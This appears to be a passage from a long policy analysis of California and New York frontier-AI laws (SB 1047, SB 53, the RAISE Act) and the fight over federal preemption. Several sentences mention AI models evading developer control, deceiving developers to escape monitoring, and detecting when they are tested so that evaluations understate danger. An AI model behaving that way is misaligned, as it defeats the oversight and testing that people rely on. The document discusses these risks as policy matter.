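The final board reserved seats for people with knowledge that Greenhut thought the state could not hire. The governor would have appointed experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, along with one member from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two more members. Nobody with a financial interest in a company the board regulated could serve. This is a sensible rule against conflicts of interest, but it would have deprived the board of some expertise by excluding most current employees of the leading laboratories, who usually own stock in them.

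Ball's school scenario would have been difficult to bring about under this text. The board's main power was to reject regulations and guidance that another agency had drafted, and it could not demand a company's records. Biased or poor teaching did not count as a critical harm. A union that wanted to slow AI tutors would have done better to lobby the attorney general, who could sue under SB 1047 but could already use consumer protection law. Ball's argument does have some support in the provision that let the politicians who appointed the board's members remove them at any time, although the bill prohibited members from taking instructions from anyone.

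Reading the text cannot settle the rest of Ball's argument, because he was predicting what later legislatures would do. A reader who shared his concerns commented on the post that having no agency might be worse. The reader expected that politicians with no regulator to lean on would respond to a scandal with a new law that was broader and subject to the same bad incentives. Federal officials have since intervened without a dedicated AI agency, using export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

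California has so far avoided creating the regulator Ball feared. Under SB 53, reports of serious incidents go to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). Before passing the bill, lawmakers also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust part of it by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### If the danger is real, is it a federal matter?

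Ball meant his argument to apply to any agency that regulates models, including a federal one, while Rinehart objected specifically to regulation by California. He wrote that if the models were dangerous in the way some people claimed, "then California shouldn't be regulating them anyway", because the job belonged to the federal government.

There are good reasons to prefer federal rules for frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who opposed a general ban on state AI laws, thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development, because a handful of companies sell much the same product across the country and the federal government was building expertise that few states could match. Adam Thierer, in testimony to a House subcommittee on September 18, 2025, added that federal officials can see classified intelligence about national security threats (Thierer (2025), in *Adam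 Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). That would matter a great deal when judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

These reasons show that a federal rule would be better than a state one, but not that a state rule would be worse than none. Rinehart needed to show the latter, because no federal law was close in September 2024. He also called the danger contested. Together, his two positions left no circumstances in which California should act, because he considered the bill premature while the danger was unproven and would have considered it a federal matter once the danger was proven.

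The history of car pollution suggests that a state can usefully act first on a national problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers began asking for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered limits of their own. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, but let California apply for a waiver.

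Greenhut quoted Rinehart's conditional and wrote that it "makes sense". That is hard to reconcile with his vaping story, since members of Congress are politicians too, and nothing in the story suggests that they would have recognized the devices. Erwin avoided this inconsistency by proposing that Congress take exclusive control of AI regulation away from the states and then choose not to regulate. He praised Congress for its "rare humility in admitting what they don't know", by which he meant that it had not rushed to regulate AI.

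### Preemption and interstate commerce

Erwin's proposal relied on preemption, the constitutional principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can therefore displace state rules on any subject it has the power to regulate. Its power over AI comes mainly from the commerce clause, which lets it regulate trade between the states, such as the sale in Ohio of a chatbot built in San Francisco.

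The Commerce Clause also limits the states a little when Congress has not acted. Thierer told the subcommittee that a state law may be unconstitutional if its costs to interstate commerce substantially outweigh its local benefits. Challengers seldom win on that ground. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. Thierer wanted Congress to act without waiting for the courts.

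Fu and Phillips-Robins write that when Congress displaces state law, it has typically supplied a federal rule in its place. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from a field without a federal scheme governing what private companies do. That scheme can be limited. In 1978 Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines and also barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services". Erwin preferred the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped governments from taxing internet access. But neither law left dangerous products without a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate aircraft safety, so the airline example offers little support for leaving frontier models without federal or state safety rules.

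### Thierer's case against the large states

Thierer made the fullest case against state regulation in "Don't Let Blue States Control Our AI Future", published in City Journal in July 2025. He argued that large Democratic states would "call the shots for the entire nation, including the red states". Developers cannot easily build a separate model for each state, so a California rule affects Texans, who have no vote in California. In testimony that September, he said the old idea of states as laboratories for trying different policies fails when one or two large states in effect impose their experiment on everyone.

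This is the best argument for federal control because it would apply even to a wise state law. But the article's figures make the problem look larger than it was for frontier developers. Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending state and local measures on AI, with over 240 of them in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. Most bills never pass, and most of those that do don't concern frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, 17 dealt with political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado imposed broad duties on developers.

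Thierer also cited a survey that found 57 definitions of "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system" in state proposals, which would be a real nuisance if they all became law. For the most advanced models, though, the states have mostly had similar requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

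The complaint that states will produce a confusing patchwork is in some tension with the complaint that one state will rule the country. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that under state regulation the most restrictive law becomes the national one in practice. If so, companies would face a single strict standard, possibly a bad one, instead of a patchwork. Both complaints can be true only where the laws cover different things or contradict each other.

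The City Journal article says almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Most of its examples concern algorithmic bias and what Thierer called the Biden-era agenda. Its only sentence on the frontier bills dismisses the safety concerns behind them as "amorphous".

### The 2025 moratorium

Thierer wrote a few weeks after Congress came close to doing what he wanted. On May 22, 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large budget measure, by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep the moratorium in the Senate's version.

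Much of the resistance to the moratorium came from Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors wrote against it, according to *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz for a five-year pause. On June 30, Thierer's employer, the R Street Institute, published his article supporting the compromise. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and helped lead the fight against the moratorium, saying "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

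Some free-market writers thought this was a serious mistake. Two weeks later, RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) argued that startups could not navigate more than 1,000 state bills and that the confusion would drive companies offshore. In late 2025, Frazier and Thierer called for "a preemptive national standard" in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, warning that the big Democratic states would otherwise impose their rules on everyone else.

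Before Thanksgiving, a House Republican leader suggested adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill. A draft executive order with a similar aim leaked at about the same time, but opposition, including from some Republican state officials, delayed it for a few weeks. On December 11, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect the following month.

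### State autonomy and an inactive Congress

Conservatives have long argued that states should govern themselves without interference from Washington, so a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws was an odd cause for them. Thierer answered that the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce to stop states from obstructing one another. On this view, a California law that controls what a Texan can buy is itself an attack on Texas's autonomy.

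That answer works for frontier models but not for the whole moratorium, which would also have stopped Texas and Utah from enforcing many of their own laws on AI within their borders. Thierer proposed a better division of authority in his September testimony. He asked Congress to preempt state regulation of frontier models and state requirements for bias audits. States would keep their general laws against harmful conduct and could still set AI policy for their own schools, police forces and elections.

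It also became less accurate to describe the dispute as one between Washington and "blue states". National Review's *Trump Is Correct: States Should Not Regulate AI* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had lobbied against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states. Some of those bills would have required transparency or safety guardrails from model developers. The column sided with the White House.

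Supporters of state laws replied that Congress had passed nothing to replace them. The data scientist Sanders and the security expert Schneier asked why anyone would restrict the only level of government able to act. They noted that carmakers, toymakers and drug companies follow rules that differ by state, and that AI companies already comply with more demanding ones in Europe. Legislators from seven states, including New York, Colorado and Minnesota, made a similar appeal with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in a letter published by the New York Senate (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*).

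Thierer acknowledged the argument in City Journal but wrote that congressional inaction does not give states "free rein over the national marketplace". He has a point, since Congress sometimes leaves a subject alone on purpose. But he also called on Congress to act "swiftly" on frontier AI, and it still has not. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, while the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At the end of that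 month, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

### How they received federal bills

If free-market writers had objected to state bills mainly because states wrote them, they should have been friendlier to federal bills. Some conservatives never claimed that they would be. The Blaze's *The right approach to AI policy* praised Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, for saying that Congress should not pass any AI regulations, but added that even staunch libertarians would accept rules to fill gaps in the law. The R Street Institute told Congress that the best approach was for "federal and state lawmakers" to avoid burdensome new regulations.

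The first major federal proposal came in September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent federal body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. In 2025 testimony, Thierer said America would never have led the world in digital technology if state computer bureaus had licensed "every aspect of interstate computing". He was criticizing state regulators, but a federal licensing office would have had the same effect. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) recorded a shift in opinion since a 2023 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, where OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked lawmakers to regulate AI. By 2025 many senators were talking instead about beating China and the burdens of European rules.

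Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on September 29, 2025, eleven days after Thierer testified. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have required developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing program before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. Frazier and Thierer did not mention this bill when they wrote later that autumn about what would happen "absent federal action", perhaps because it was about testing rather than overriding the states. But they also called the state regulations "unnecessary" because existing law already protected consumers and civil rights. That reasoning would also count against many new federal rules, and it has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

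Reason opposed the two most prominent bills of 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu had led the House task force on AI with Obernolte. Kevin Frazier, in an interview with Thierer for Lawfare, had suggested that Lieu and Obernolte might counter the usual complaint that Congress lacks expertise. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Ibrahim (2026) wrote that the bill would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do it. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation involving a $100 million model. Ibrahim called this "sweeping power" and warned of serious harm to competition and security.

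In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligent AI and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Del Schlangen's November column in Reason made a strong objection to the drafting. One of the six traits is the capacity to automate AI research, which today's models already have, according to the sponsors' own press release, so the bill would ban systems that the leading laboratories use now. Schlangen's broader complaint was that the bill would ban systems "for what they could do rather than the harm they have done". Others had made the same argument for waiting about California.

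Neither column objected that the wrong level of government was acting. Reason's writers evidently did not find a rule acceptable just because it was federal. But both bills went much further than SB 1047, which did not ban any type of AI outright or let any official shut down a model without going to court. The columns therefore do not show how Reason would have responded to a federal version of SB 1047.

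### The federal rules they would accept

Thierer came closest to accepting such a law. He told the subcommittee that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money. He was also open to "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules", subject to strict cost-benefit analysis. Published safety plans and a duty of reasonable care could fit that description. His preference for federal rules seems genuine, though he wanted state laws on frontier models gone whether or not Congress adopted these duties.

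Rinehart preferred a milder approach. A few days before his September 2024 article, the federal AI Safety Institute had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine major new models before release. He wrote that this route had "its own problems" but was "far better than SB 1047". The agreements were voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could have withdrawn. Ball had proposed in Lawfare that Congress preempt state regulation of models, but he later supported SB 53. He evidently cared more about that law's content than about which government had passed it.

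Other think tanks attached conditions that would exclude most laws written before a disaster. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) advised Congress to act where existing laws "are demonstrated to come up short", and described fears of an AI apocalypse as highly speculative. Frazier's *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026), written for Cato, discussed a proposal to copy FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. It called for new oversight only for clear market failures or where uncertainty about the rules was holding back important development. A catastrophe that kills bystanders is a textbook market failure, because the company and its customers do not bear most of the loss. Frazier's test could therefore justify safety rules, depending on how clear the failure has to be.

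Cato moved further in the autumn of 2026. On October 9, Londono (2026) discussed Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* and wrote that a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". Four days later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step", but said it left some questions unanswered.

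After the November elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) proposed that Congress pass "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". The argument was partly that a modest law was the most likely to pass, because many members of the new Congress wanted strict rules but the president, who could veto any bill, did not. Two years earlier, Erwin had hoped that Congress would assume authority over AI and then choose not to regulate it.

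## What the veto accepted, and the weaker laws that followed

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, as the free-market columnists had wanted, but he rejected several of their main arguments. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law on the same subject, and New York later adopted a close copy. These laws left out most of what the columnists had criticized in SB 1047, so the columnists' reactions help show whether they had objected to that bill's drafting or to any law about catastrophic risk.

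### The veto message and the columns

Newsom addressed most of the columnists' arguments in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

| Argument against SB 1047 | Who made it | Newsom's position |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe is fictional | Greenhut | Disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" |
| Lawmakers should wait for harm | Thierer, Reason | Disagreed: "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" |
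| The evidence does not yet support this bill | Ball, Rinehart | Agreed |
| The bill threatens innovation | Nearly all of them | Agreed |
| Lawmakers should regulate uses, not models | Heritage, R Street | Largely agreed, since the bill ignored whether a use was high-risk |
| A model's size is a poor guide to its danger | Heritage, R Street | Agreed, but worried about dangerous small models |
| Washington should write the rules | Rinehart, Thierer | Disagreed: a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
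| The bill would harm open-source AI | Reason, Ball | Did not mention it |

Newsom and Thierer both asked for evidence. Thierer wanted evidence of actual harm, while Newsom wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI's capabilities were heading. The work he praised included the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure. Lawmakers can use research like this to justify a law before anyone gets hurt. Newsom's position was closest to that of Ball, who had asked for a clearer demonstration that models could contribute to a catastrophe.

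Newsom and the free-market writers both thought the compute threshold was a poor guide to danger, but they drew opposite conclusions. Heritage argued that size does not make a model dangerous, so the bill covered models it should have left alone. Newsom argued that the bill covered too few models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models" might turn out to be just as dangerous. A bill that met his objection would have placed duties on more developers, including the startups that the columnists wanted to protect.

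Newsom also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict functions, only the release of unsafe models. He was right about customers, who could have used a released model for anything otherwise legal, but the developer's duties would have continued after release.

### Did the columns influence him?

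Newsom's veto message names no columnist or think tank. R Street and its partners had written to him a month earlier, and Greenhut's column ran in a large California newspaper, so he or his staff may well have read both. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were also campaigning against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi and eight other California members of Congress had publicly opposed it. Any of these opponents could have persuaded him that the bill threatened innovation. He explicitly rejected the argument most characteristic of the free-market columns, that lawmakers should wait for harm.

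Some of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's stated reasons either. Mowshowitz thought Newsom had feared the effect on the industry, yielded to lobbying, or acted to further his presidential ambitions. He pointed out that Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before complaining that it did not cover enough models. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether anyone in California believed this was the real reason for the veto.

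Newsom's later conduct supports their doubts about that complaint. He signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, places lighter duties on smaller companies, and applies whether or not a model has a high-risk use. He may have thought a disclosure law was less likely to give people a false sense of security than one meant to prevent disasters, but gaps in coverage were evidently not enough to make him veto a bill.

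Greenhut played down the lobbying. He granted that the veto was a win for technology companies and venture capitalists, but thought the main issue was how a free society should treat promising inventions. He added that everyone should be relieved "whatever Newsom's reasoning". Drafts of the veto message or records of the governor's meetings would be much better evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill. Without them, the columns look like a small part of a large campaign whose members often made the same arguments.

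### How the bill's opponents read the veto

Greenhut wrote that Newsom had "sensibly considered" the bill's effect on one of the state's emerging industries. He also quoted Assemblymember Jim Wood, who admitted to knowing "very little" about AI but would rather risk getting the law wrong than see nobody act. Greenhut called this a misguided way to make rules. He reported that the governor had promised to keep looking for other ways to regulate AI, but did not mention that Newsom had refused to wait for a catastrophe.

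R Street quoted Newsom more selectively. It said he had rejected the bill because of "the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. Newsom began that sentence by warning that smaller models might be at least as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. R Street also quoted his remark that regulation must keep pace with technology, but left out his refusal, at the start of the same paragraph, to wait for a catastrophe. It expected the debate over frontier models to move to Washington and hoped that other states would not copy California's approach. By the end of 2025, California and New York had enacted laws on frontier models.

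Ball predicted events better because he took the whole veto message seriously. In Hyperdimensional he called the veto wise, since the bill was "biting off more than it could chew", but he also quoted the passage that R Street had left out and told readers to expect another California bill. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements (the last two ended up in SB 53), and expected serious work on any one of them to produce something sensible.

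### The expert report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics and policy experts to advise him on AI safeguards. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill. Reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it.

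The report's most important disagreement with the columnists is about what counts as evidence. It argued that sound policy draws on simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harm, and noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. This answers the claim in R Street's letter that the harms were theoretical because no real-world examples existed.

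The comparison has limits because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has a comparable theory of AI disasters. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that methods for testing models were "nascent and ad hoc". They also reported that some experts thought AI-enabled biological attacks, serious hacking and loss of control were decades away, while others expected large-scale harm within months. They recommended a test that a skeptical columnist could have accepted, which was for lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

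They responded to the uncertainty by proposing to make companies produce more evidence. They recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They drew partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had kept damaging research from the public, but said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Like Ball, they worried that early choices limit later ones. Ball had used this concern to argue against early regulation, but they cited the early internet, whose designers' decisions persisted after new risks appeared, and concluded that developers should build in safety from the beginning.

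The report also described how much had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the company's early warning for models close to giving significant help with major cyberattacks. New evidence suggested that models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might understate the danger. Newsom had said SB 1047 lacked this kind of trajectory analysis.

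*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, noted the irony that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed. The main exception was legal liability, which the report hardly discussed.

### From the report to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

According to Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025), Wiener, who wrote both California bills, revised SB 53 to follow the report more closely. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. In July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed adding annual outside audits from 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Lawmakers removed the audits before the final vote and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

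New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that lawmakers had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments replaced the original text with one that repeats much of SB 53 word for word.

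The table compares the vetoed bill with California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act, *S. 8828*.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
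| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; follow a safety protocol; hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Same as SB 53; large developers must also register and share the regulator's costs |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Full shutdown | Required for models and copies the developer controls | Not required | Not required |
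| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue for violations and seek damages and court orders | Attorney general can seek penalties, but there is no new duty of care | Same as SB 53, and no private right to sue |
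| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Catastrophic risk | "Critical harm": mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | A foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

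SB 53 and the RAISE Act turned the central duty of SB 1047 into a statement of intent. Both laws say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but neither requires it. A large developer must still follow the framework it publishes and can be penalized for breaking it. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since the laws list the subjects a framework must cover but do not say how safe a model has to be.

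The penalties for violating disclosure duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but neither law sets a fine if it doesn't.

SB 53 also does less than SB 1047 to meet Newsom's demand that regulation keep pace with technology. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed SB 1047's compute threshold. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology will review the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

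Transformer called California's enforcement "more 'trust' than 'verify'", because without audits the state would depend heavily on employees to reveal that a company had broken its promises. It added that published safety policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Columnists who wanted to rely on existing negligence law had a reason to welcome SB 53, since it gives victims better evidence.

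### Which objections survived

Several of the strongest objections to SB 1047 do not apply to SB 53. SB 53 does not hold developers of open-weight models responsible for what other people build from them, and it does not require companies to be able to shut a model down. It creates no frontier AI agency, and its penalties are small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

New York's law is more open to Ball's criticism of regulators. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, consider further reporting requirements, and charge large developers for its costs. California's lawmakers had removed a similar fee-charging body from SB 1047. Large developers must file a statement with the office to operate a frontier model in New York, although the law gives the office no express power to reject the statement. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive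 power over AI* objected to the powers of state officials rather than to the idea of catastrophic risk.

Critics of SB 53 complained instead about trade secrets, paperwork and a patchwork of state laws. Only the complaint about trade secrets was really new, since R Street had warned in 2024 that copies of SB 1047 would create a "confusing compliance nightmare", and its coalition letter had complained of compliance costs. Transformer reported that industry representatives mostly raised these points in Wiener's office rather than in opinion columns.

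The objection about trade secrets is the weakest of the three. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of information they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

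The complaint about paperwork is partly fair, because a large developer can face a penalty for a missing document even if nobody was harmed. But smaller frontier developers only have to publish items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large companies must add summaries of their risk assessments, which they can include in the model documentation many already publish.

As for the patchwork of state laws, the Carnegie Endowment found that New York's law largely matches California's, SB 53. The laws still differ, but a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours can meet the ordinary deadline in both states. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety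 agreement with a federal agency. The final law instead allows a state office to accept an equivalent federal standard, and only for incident reports.

### Who softened and who did not

Ball changed his position the most. In September 2025, shortly after leaving his job as a White House adviser on AI, he told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident SB 53 would become law that month. He did not think it would calm public fears about AI, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." Tran lists him among the opponents of SB 1047 who praised SB 53, along with Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Ben Brooks, who had warned about the effects on open source. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description fits SB 1047's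 shutdown requirement better than the rest of the bill, which mostly let companies choose their own precautions.

Greenhut's tone softened, but his principles did not change. In his 2025 commentary on SB 53 for the R Street Institute, he wrote that government should regulate AI "as little as possible" and that Congress should set any rules, but he called most of California's new AI laws "manageable for the industry". The objections about trade secrets and compliance burdens appear in two opening paragraphs, which he then revealed ChatGPT had largely written. He said he could not take issue with its summary. He did not repeat his claim that the catastrophe was fictional, although SB 53 is about the same kind of catastrophe. In The American Spectator that autumn, he criticized the drafting of SB 1047, which he remembered as "a convoluted mess".

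Thierer did not soften his position. In September 2025 testimony that Greenhut quoted, he warned that states were importing a European "regulate-first" philosophy in place of America's "try-first" one. That is a poor description of SB 53, which lets a developer release a model without permission as long as it publishes a report by the day of release. Thierer also appears in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, a 2025 article that does not discuss SB 53. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the magazine that a state experiment stops being an experiment "once the fumes escape the hood", but his example was a set of California privacy rules. The article mentions an AI accident only as something that might push Congress to act.

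Rinehart estimated the cost of the RAISE Act and also told Reason that it put "checking boxes" ahead of results. The amendments addressed much of his complaint that the act stacked one safety requirement on another. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the audits are gone, and the final text has no general standard of reasonable safety.

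The R Street Institute, Chilson and several trade associations had also asked New York's lawmakers to reconsider the original RAISE Act. In R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, they recommended enforcing existing laws against misuse and supporting "research into AI safety and alignment". The signers evidently thought that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, deserved study.

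After Newsom signed SB 53, Logan Kolas argued in *NY's AI laws won’t work. We need a national framework* that the RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. That was a reasonable criticism of the version then awaiting Hochul's signature, but the amendments made it obsolete. Kolas also wrote that Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for its vague mandates, but that complaint does not appear in the veto message. His remaining objection, that weapons risks are a matter for Congress, applies equally to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, and no state could answer it by redrafting its bill.

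Salib, in his commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, had accused Ball and Frazier of agreeing that catastrophic AI risks need targeted laws and then opposing every bill. The charge does not hold for Ball, who supported SB 53. His support also shows that he did not object to basing a law on catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and it requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring. In 2024 Ball had dismissed similar language about escaping models as science fiction, but he was willing to accept it in a lighter law and with newer evidence.

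Frazier fits Salib's description better, since he and Thierer were still calling state AI rules unnecessary in late 2025. Thierer, Kolas and R Street objected mainly to states regulating AI at all, and made much the same case against state laws on bias and privacy. They were therefore not reacting to catastrophic risk in particular, and they kept objecting when bills were better drafted. Greenhut objected even more broadly. He distrusted nearly all AI regulation, though he accepted a few modest rules, such as safeguards for children's chatbots.

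SB 53 is an easy test, however, because a writer can support a law that makes companies describe their precautions and still oppose one that makes them take any. Some critics may have said little about SB 53 because it required so little. A federal version would be a harder test for Thierer and Kolas because it would remove their objection to state regulation, but Congress has not passed one.
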